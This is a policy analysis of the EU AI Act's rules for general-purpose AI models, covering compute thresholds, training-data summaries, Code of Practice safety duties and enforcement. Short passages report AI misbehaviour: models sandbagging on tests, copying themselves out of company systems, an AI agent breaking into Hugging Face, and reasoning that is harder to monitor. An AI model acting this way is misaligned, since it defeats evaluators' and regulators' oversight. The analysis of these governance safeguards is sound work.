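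**Model expansion.** A developer can also add parameters to a trained model and train the enlarged version. This takes less compute than training a model of the same size from scratch, because part of the enlarged model is already trained. Estimates of the saving range from 20% to 76%. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for such models to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or to 2 × 10²⁴ to allow for the largest savings. The EU already counts compute cumulatively, so it covers models whose original training and expansion together exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, even if neither does alone.

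**Compute at the time of use.** Many models now do better when they use more compute to work through a problem in steps, or to produce many answers and select the best. Neither the EU nor the American thresholds count this compute, because it is used after training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

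They propose converting the extra compute per request into its training equivalent. By their figures, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would normally use about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. If that rose to 10¹⁴, they would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10²⁶, well above the EU threshold. They admit that enforcement would be difficult, because it could involve hundreds of models, and that the expense of answering every request this way might discourage developers. But that expense is falling. Epoch reports that the cost of running language models at a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

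*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that once compute at the time of use counts, the threshold depends on how someone uses the model, so a single model could be above it for one customer and below it for another. The provider could not know before training whether the threshold would apply, which removes one of the main advantages of using compute as a trigger. The paper suggests a possible compromise in which the law covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training and also those above some lower figure that run with a lot of compute. It notes that this approach also has limits, since a model at the level of GPT-4 would probably waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in compute at the time of use.

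### Other triggers

Capability tests measure dangerous abilities more directly than training compute does. A distilled model that can find and exploit security flaws in software scores high even if its training used little compute. But tests are little help before training, because forecasts of their results are unreliable. A low score may only reflect how the testers worded their prompts, since small changes in wording can alter results a great deal. Developers can choose favorable tests, and a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Outsiders need access and expertise to check for these problems.

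If capability were the only trigger, every developer would have to test every model to learn whether the law applied to it. Using compute as a first filter makes testing affordable, but it misses capable models trained with less compute than the threshold. The EU addresses this by reserving the power to designate models below the threshold.

"Effective compute" tries to combine the two measures. It is the compute a model would have needed without the efficiency improvements made since some reference model. If a new method halves the compute required, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would solve the efficiency problem if people could agree on how to measure it, but the result depends on which test they use and whether they run it before or after fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler think companies can use effective compute internally but advise regulators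 against using it for now.

Users are easier to count, and a trigger based on their number would cover models whose failure would affect many people. But this number can't be known before release, and a model that is dangerous in the hands of a few experts could have very few users. Heim and Koessler suggest using the number of users alongside compute.

A law could also use a company's revenue or its spending on AI research and development as a trigger. Revenue appears in company accounts and shows who can afford to comply, which is why some American laws use it together with compute. But it lags behind the technology, so a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything has none. A retailer or carmaker may also have billions in revenue and train only one modest model. Spending on AI research and development is a better sign of who is working on the most capable systems. It includes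 failed experiments, reinforcement learning and the training of a teacher model that never goes on sale, so a company could not avoid the trigger by moving work from one method to another. Officials would need firm accounting rules, because companies could otherwise assign the costs to other departments or subsidiaries.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company rather than the model, with a trigger such as the company's total spending on AI research. Governments supervise banks in a similar way, by looking at how the whole institution manages its risks. Company-level duties could cover security, staff procedures and the internal use of unreleased models, which the EU's rules handle poorly because they focus on placing models on the market. Officials would also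 spend less time deciding whether an updated model is a new one.

A company-based rule still needs a way to decide which of a large developer's models to test. It can also miss a small company that distils a leading model, or fine-tunes an open-weight one, for a few million dollars. Such a company could fall below both the spending threshold and 10²⁵ FLOP, and only testing would identify its model.

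## What the EU asks of every general-purpose model provider

Providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold do not have to file a notification, but the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties that apply to every provider: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, informing companies that build on the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content.

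Providers can show that they meet the first three duties by following the Code of Practice, whose transparency and copyright chapters are meant for all of them. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must convince the Commission in some other way that it complies. For the summary, every provider must use the Commission's template, according to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025).

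### The technical file

Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must describe the model's architecture, number of parameters and intended tasks. The provider must also explain how it trained and tested the model and why it made the main design choices. The documentation also records where the training data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned it, and how much compute and energy the training used.

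The Code's Model Documentation Form turns this list into a questionnaire. Each item is marked for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier sections would enter its training compute, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in a row meant only for the authorities. The rows on input formats and acceptable uses would also go to its customers. Signatories update the form when the model changes and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release.

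The provider has to write the file but doesn't have to send it until the AI Office asks. National authorities can have the AI Office request it on their behalf, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly wanted developers to submit much of the same information to a national register before deployment. The EU's approach spares officials documents they may never read, but they can learn about a problem from the file only if they already have a reason to request it.

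### Information for companies that build on the model

A software firm that uses someone else's model to build a chatbot for handling insurance claims needs to know what the model does badly, and it may have duties of its own under the Act. Annex XII entitles the firm to a shorter set of documents covering the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The provider must offer these documents without being asked and keep them up to date. Signatories to the Code also answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

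The documentation requirements are weakest on test results. Article 53 requires documents that give builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, but Annex XII does not list evaluation results among the minimum contents. The provider can also withhold trade secrets. A firm concerned that the chatbot may not treat claimants equally may still have to run its own tests.

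There is little evidence on whether the Code has improved documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared 39 models and found that those from Code signatories scored slightly higher on transparency than the others, averaging 27.6 against 26.3. Nearly all of the advantage came from documents on use and deployment, which commercial providers need anyway to control what their customers do. Signatories were no more open about training data or compute. These scores provide little evidence about the technical file, because signatories can fill in the whole Model Documentation Form without publishing any of it.

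### Representatives and open models

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market, so that officials have someone within the EU to deal with. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical file, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

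Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the technical file, supply the information for builders or appoint a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the parameters along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. A model with a research-only licence does not qualify. The European Commission also excludes from the exemption models whose providers make money from access to them.

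The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models are already transparent. Anyone can inspect an open model's architecture, but nobody can read a list of training texts off its parameters, so it makes sense that open providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary. Under the exemption, a firm that builds on an open model does lose the right to be told how the provider cleaned its data.

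### The copyright policy

EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has opted out. A provider's copyright policy must set out how the provider finds and respects these opt-outs. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) points out that this duty applies wherever the training took place, as long as the model is on the EU market. The Act does not require the provider to publish the policy or revise it at set intervals.

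The Code's copyright chapter is more specific. Signatories promise that their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, will not bypass paywalls, will avoid sites that courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently, and will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Signatories also promise to take steps against output that infringes copyright and to name a contact for complaints. Anthropic's *Model training notice* says that the company's crawler respects robots.txt and does not enter password-protected pages or get around CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

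Robots.txt helps a newspaper more than it helps a photographer whose pictures appear in the newspaper, because only the website's owner can edit the file. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) favours the opt-out over requiring a licence for every work, but argues that it needs standardised, machine-readable reservations. Industry also worries about who will choose the standard. In *Copyright & AI*, published by a technology trade association, Wham (2026) warns that the Commission could make AI development harder and more expensive by mandating opt-out methods that don't work. Rights holders have complained that the Code demands too little. In March 2025 a group of them said that a draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" (Fortune, 2025).

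### What goes into the public summary

The summary is the only one of the four documents that every provider must publish. It must appear by the day of release on the provider's website and wherever the provider distributes the model. If further training makes it out of date, the provider updates it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

The template, which the Commission published with its reasoning in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), starts with the provider, the model and the approximate amount of each type of data. It then requires different levels of detail for different sources:

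| Source of training data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| The provider's own crawling | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
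| Users | Whether it trained on their chats or on data from its other products, and which products |
| Output of other AI models | The names of models on the market, and information about any others |

The last part covers how the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. Small and medium-sized companies can list only the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer.

The summary for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models, is one of the best available. It names the four models it covers, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and gives an email address for questions (Swiss National AI Institute, 2026). Switzerland is outside the EU, but the field for an authorised representative contains only the template's own instruction, probably because an open model doesn't need a representative. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* page, the institute declares that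 it used crawlers but gives no further details about them.

Some of the categories are too broad to tell models apart. The template has three size ranges for text, and the largest is "more than 10 trillion tokens". The worked model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would fall in that range, and so would one trained on 50 trillion. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, compared summaries for eleven models and found SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, in the same range as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. He found the question about user data more revealing. OpenAI and Meta answered yes, while the open European projects he looked at answered no.

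The rule on public datasets also leaves out a lot. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. If all 15 trillion tokens of the worked model came from public datasets, the cut-off would be 450 billion tokens. A collection of four million books, at 100,000 tokens each, would total 400 billion, so the provider could describe it in general terms without naming it.

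The list of domains has a bigger gap, because it covers only websites that the provider crawled itself or had others crawl for it. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use, counts as a public dataset, so a provider that relies on it doesn't have to list any websites.

Even for its own crawling, a provider has some choice about what "top 10%" means. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether to rank text, image and video sites separately or together, and how to measure their size. If a provider ranks them together by file size, video sites could push newspapers off the list. Open Future, which campaigns for a more open internet, had proposed separate rankings for each type of data in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025). It thinks the Commission's wording lets companies pick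 whichever measure reveals least.

### What reviewers found

In the first months, very few providers published a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four in a search that ran until January 2026, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. None was from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Some of these companies had published a few sentences instead. OpenAI's description of GPT-5's data mentions only public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate (quoted in full in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, 2025).

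Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on 242 points, grouped into transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and usefulness (whether readers can find it, understand it and act on it). The first Apertus summary scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information.

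The big companies began to publish summaries as enforcement approached. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them in its *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which it could find none. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. The best grades went to small open developers, such as France's Pleias.

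These grades call for some caution. The researchers count the template's optional fields as compulsory, so a C does not prove that a provider broke the law. A provider can also score well because it has little to disclose. Bria AI, for example, trained its image model only on licensed data and got full marks for its section on crawling. One of the study's authors also leads AI policy at the Mozilla Foundation, which had worked with Open Future on a more demanding template.

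The specific omissions are better evidence than the grades. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were included. Mistral had not named its crawlers, and a website owner needs those names to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters for illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

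The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, and the researchers found several others by accident. Nobody keeps an official list of them. A register in which providers had to enter a link would solve this problem without anyone having to judge the models.

### Can a rights holder use it?

The Act's preamble says that the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise their rights. Copyright holders need this help because they can rarely see what is in the training data. In a Hungarian case, for example, the press publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the national court referred questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. The non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the Court that these two were hypothetical, partly because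 nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

A complete list of the top 10% of domains could give a large publisher some of that evidence. It would be much less useful to a novelist, who needs to know about particular books, or to a small website outside the top 10%. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary. The AI Office will not check individual works.

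The European Commission defends the limits by noting that the Act requires a "summary", which the preamble says should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed". The Commission also had to protect trade secrets. The template therefore requires little information about licensed data, since the rights holders already know about their own contracts, and none about the exact proportions in which a provider mixed its sources.

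Developers have long kept their training data secret, and Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described it as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The mix of sources probably has commercial value, but the case for hiding the list of domains is weaker. Open Future argues that the leading developers all train on roughly the same public web, so complete lists would be nearly identical and wouldn't help competitors. Nobody can confirm this until providers publish the lists, but if it is true, the lists would expose companies to more risk from lawsuits than from competitors.

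Companies have also objected to the "technical complexity" of the task and said that they cannot trace every source, according to Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement*. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues reply that if small research teams can fill in the template, well-funded laboratories can too. This is a fair answer for most of the template, which consists of tick boxes and short descriptions. It is less convincing for the questions about where the data came from, because a small team that trains on a few well-documented datasets has much less to trace than a company with years of web crawls and user data.

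The Commission allows for this in models released before 2 August 2025, which have the later deadline of August 2027. Their providers may leave gaps in the summary if the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to recover, as long as they explain why. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than a week too late to get the extra two years. Open Future worries that companies could present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline. The AI Office is already pursuing newer models, and at the end of August 2026 it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

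## What the EU adds for models with systemic risk

Providers of models with systemic risk have four duties on top of the documentation, copyright policy and training summary that every provider owes. Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* page, requires them to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
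- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Open-weight models get no exemption from these duties, according to the European Commission.

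Article 55 sets no limit on acceptable risk and no deadline in days for reporting an incident. Until a formal European standard exists, providers can rely for these details on the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter turns the article into ten commitments, down from 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) four months earlier. Markus Anderljung, a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of the nine chairs and vice-chairs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

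### A safety framework, written during training

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier sections has signed the Code and notifies the Commission on the day training starts. It then has four weeks to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it finds and handles systemic risks. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full on the Future of Life Institute's page of that name, also requires adoption at least two weeks before release, but here the four-week deadline comes first. The developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adoption, so officials can read it about five weeks into a nine-week training run.

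The framework lists the points at which the company will run quick tests on a model, for instance after a certain amount of training compute. It sets out how the company will judge whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. The company must also estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now, and disclose whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its release decisions. The company reviews the framework at least once a year.

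The Code also assigns responsibility for managing risk inside the company. A board committee oversees the process, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or product development. The chapter does not give this executive a veto over releases. Internal auditors report to the board on whether the process is adequate. Companies can use other structures. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a legal analysis and a checklist because this part of the Code most needed clarifying.

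### Finding and measuring the risks

The developer must always examine four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier to cause or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
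- **Harmful manipulation:** the model strategically distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other risks, drawing on a long list of examples that includes major accidents, damage to public mental health, loss of privacy and the concentration of power. It lists only the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic, so it would leave out an ordinary factual error in a chatbot's answer.

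For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how it could lead to harm. In a biological weapons scenario, for example, a graduate student with basic laboratory skills might use the model to work out why an experiment keeps failing. The developer then gathers evidence from the scientific literature and from tests on the model. Its testers must be at least as good at getting answers out of the model as the student would be. They also need a version with as few safeguards as possible, because they would learn little about what the model can do if it refused every question about viruses. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

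The developer uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability range with a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". Two developers can therefore describe the same risk in ways that officials cannot compare.

### Risk tiers and acceptance criteria

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer sorts models into risk tiers. For the four risks above, the Code requires each developer to define its own tiers in terms of measurable capabilities and to include at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, the developer can use different criteria if tiers don't suit those risks.

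Suppose the developer sets its second biological tier at the point where access to the model doubles novices' success rate at a laboratory task, a 100% increase. In its tests, the increase is 70%. That is below the tier, but the Code requires a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of the model's ability, later improvements may add more, and users may find ways around the safeguards. If the developer sets its margin so that any increase above 50% counts as reaching the tier, the model needs second-tier safeguards.

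The Code does not set the size of the margin either. A competitor could start its second tier at a threefold improvement and release an identical model with lighter safeguards, if it justified the choice in its framework.

A developer that finds the risk unacceptable must reduce it before going ahead. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, block certain outputs, limit access to vetted users or withhold the model's parameters, and must then repeat the assessment. If the model is already on the market, the developer may have to restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it. The commitment also covers further development and use, so signatories have promised more for unreleased models than the Act's release-based rules clearly require.

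### Outside evaluators

The developer must normally also have independent evaluators test the model. These evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and must not depend on the developer for money or management. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. It must also report whether and how their findings influenced its decision to go ahead, but the evaluators cannot stop a release.

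A developer can do without independent external evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also do without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which requires benchmark scores that are essentially no higher and no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The earlier model can be one that was released before the Code appeared in July 2025 and never had to go through the procedure. This second exception should matter little for new flagship models, which developers usually build to outperform earlier ones.

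A developer that signs the Code can choose any qualified evaluator. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. The Code did not require Anthropic to use that institute, however experienced it was.

After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot sue or block them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These tests may catch problems the first evaluators missed, but only after the public has started using the model.

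### Protecting the parameters

Anyone who steals the model's parameters can remove all of these safeguards. Under the Code, the developer must therefore name the attackers it is defending against. At a minimum, it must be able to withstand a team of about ten experienced professionals who start with no access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also guard against its own staff and against the model copying itself out of the company's systems. It has to defend against state-backed hackers only if it expects them to attack, as a leading laboratory presumably should.

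The security measures include encrypting the model's parameters, recording every device that stores them and running background checks on people who can access them. A developer can use an alternative to a listed measure if it achieves the same purpose. These duties end once the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. They also do not apply to a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

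### The report to the AI Office

The developer sets all of this out in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office must be able to read by the time the model goes on the market. Only national security laws can justify redactions. The report contains:

- a description of the model, how the developer trained it and how it expects people to use it
- the relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
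- the safeguards, the security measures and any available reports by outside evaluators
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

The random samples make it harder for a developer to show only flattering examples, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. The list of conditions may be just as useful. If the worked model's developer writes that the biological risk is acceptable as long as users cannot remove the safeguards through fine-tuning, and someone removes them that way a month later, the developer must revise its report. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the original justification, it must finish a new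 assessment before releasing the change.

A developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The developer must still send an interim version without delay, explaining why it decided to proceed and what has changed in the wider risk landscape. It can therefore submit the test results and the description of the safeguards up to three weeks after the public has started using the model.

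The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

### Incident deadlines

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code replaces this with a number of days, which depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
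|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If a power station suffers irreversible damage on 1 March and the company discovers on 10 March that the attackers had used its model, the report is due by 12 March. Indirect involvement counts, and a reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

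The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company can analyse the causes later. It must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* page notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives providers some leeway. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the model repository (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). An attack of that kind appears to belong in the five-day row. But the Commission later had to ask both OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Either the companies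 had not reported everything or the Commission wanted more than the Code requires them to report.

### How close this comes to a licence

The provider decides whether its model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office can object, but the provider does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

This is legally very different from a licence, because a provider can release the model on the day it submits the report, before any official has read it. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate the model's risks, but it does not expressly forbid the release of a model whose risks are unacceptable. The commitment not to proceed in that case comes from the Code. The Commission can investigate and ultimately order a model off the market, but it has to initiate that process itself.

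In practice the difference may be smaller. A provider has to assemble much the same evidence as a licence applicant and argue that its model is safe enough. The AI Office sees the framework long before release and can tell the company if it finds the criteria too lax. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of euros on a model has good reason to settle such a dispute early, since an order to withdraw a popular product would cost it far more than a delay. In the rules' first year, the European Commission offered to work closely with signatories so that their models could reach the market without delay. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has also spoken of guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to spend doing so, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

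The AI Office can also influence all signatories' criteria at once through a task force it chairs. Some frameworks contain "marginal risk" clauses, which typically let a company relax its safeguards if competitors' models already pose the same danger. After a meeting in July 2026, the Office announced that companies may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. The Office thus narrowed what counts as acceptable without approving or refusing any model.

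This influence is greatest when a company fears an objection. If the company expects none, or thinks the Office is too busy to read the report, the procedure is in effect only a duty to file. An objection made after an open-weight model is released comes too late.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

The Code had 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). An April 2026 copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 28, and the Commission's September 2026 list had 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Between those two lists, eight names disappeared and one new company joined. None of the eight, which include Lawise and Cyber Institute, is a leading model developer. The Commission's page does not explain the departures, but signatories can withdraw at any time.

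xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta signed nothing, having announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, as UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* recounts. No major Chinese developer is on the list, neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek. Chinese companies were, however, among the more than 30 that received the Commission's requests for information in August 2026. Arab48 reports that these also concerned safety and security, and that the Commission has not named the recipients.

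The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies follow the safety procedure. Several signatories, such as Pleias, build small models, and a provider without a systemic-risk model has no Article 55 duties. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of doing so. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code and explains why its own are good enough. If Meta, for example, used no outside evaluators for a systemic-risk model, it could argue that its internal tests were equally reliable, and the Commission would assess that argument. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, although they have not promised to meet its specific deadlines.

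Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing does not prove that a company complies. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI has published an explanation of how its safety work matches the Code, but this is also the company's own account.

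### Relying on the provider's word

The main criticism of the system is that its strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this point with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to be able to verify what providers claim, for instance about compute and evaluation results.

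Martino Lena makes a different objection, which would hold even if every declaration were true. Many decisions in a safety assessment look technical but are judgements about how much risk to take, and the Code lets providers decide which of them to disclose and how fully to justify them. One of her examples comes from the published safety report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That was a cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures and report its model as less dangerous.

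Her other example from the same document is more worrying. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, released the model anyway, and treated its underlying alignment (how far its aims match its developer's intentions) as the main safeguard. Under the Code, a provider should tell the AI Office about such a change, because the Code lists reasoning that is harder for humans to read as an example of a material change in risk. But it sets no threshold for how much loss of monitoring is too much. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which providers make such judgements, so that each provider has to explain its choice at every point and officials can compare the choices.

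The drafters do not directly explain why they left the decision to providers. One likely reason is their view, stated in the preamble, that the best ways of understanding and ensuring safety are still developing, so the Code should leave room for better methods. By the third draft, they had ruled out key performance indicators and tightened the reporting duties instead. They also mention "challenging legal constraints". A voluntary code probably could not have given the AI Office a power of approval that the Act does not contain.

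The argument from immature science supports flexible test methods better than it supports letting developers set their own risk limits. A developer probably knows best how to test its own model for help with biological weapons, but it has no similar expertise in how much extra danger the public should accept, and it gains financially if the public accepts more. If officials fixed the limits instead, they would have to do so with little evidence and might set them badly for every company at once.

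The drafters thought reports alone would not be enough. In the statement they published with the chapter, they called for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and a unit to follow developments at the frontier. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. According to Soares, the safety unit had 38 people in July 2026, days before enforcement began.

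## How the EU enforces the rules

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and test models itself, instead of relying on what providers choose to tell it. The Commission can also order a provider to change or withdraw a model, and can fine it. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act, and many were slow to prepare. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact point, though the deadline was the previous August.

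### From a question to a fine

An inquiry can start with the AI Office's own monitoring, but outsiders can also prompt one. Article 89 lets a company that builds on a model complain that the provider has broken the Act. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool for the public and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The Scientific Panel can send an alert under Article 90. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if at least a third of the panel's members agree, though the AI Office may refuse.

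Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier sections reports that users cannot remove its biological safeguards through fine-tuning, and the AI Office doubts this. The Commission can request the test records under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. If the records are insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92.

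If the tests show that fine-tuning removes the safeguards, the Commission can order the developer under Article 93 to reduce the risk, or to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The developer can also offer commitments, for instance to let only vetted customers fine-tune the model, and the Commission can make these binding.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of testing. The Commission can ask for the model's parameters, its source code and access to the servers that host it, including every level of access that the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could read the evaluators' questions and train its next model to answer them.

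The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. This is the closest the EU comes to refusing a licence. But the Commission must first find, at least provisionally, that the provider has infringed the Act, whereas a licensing authority could refuse because the applicant had not shown that its model was safe.

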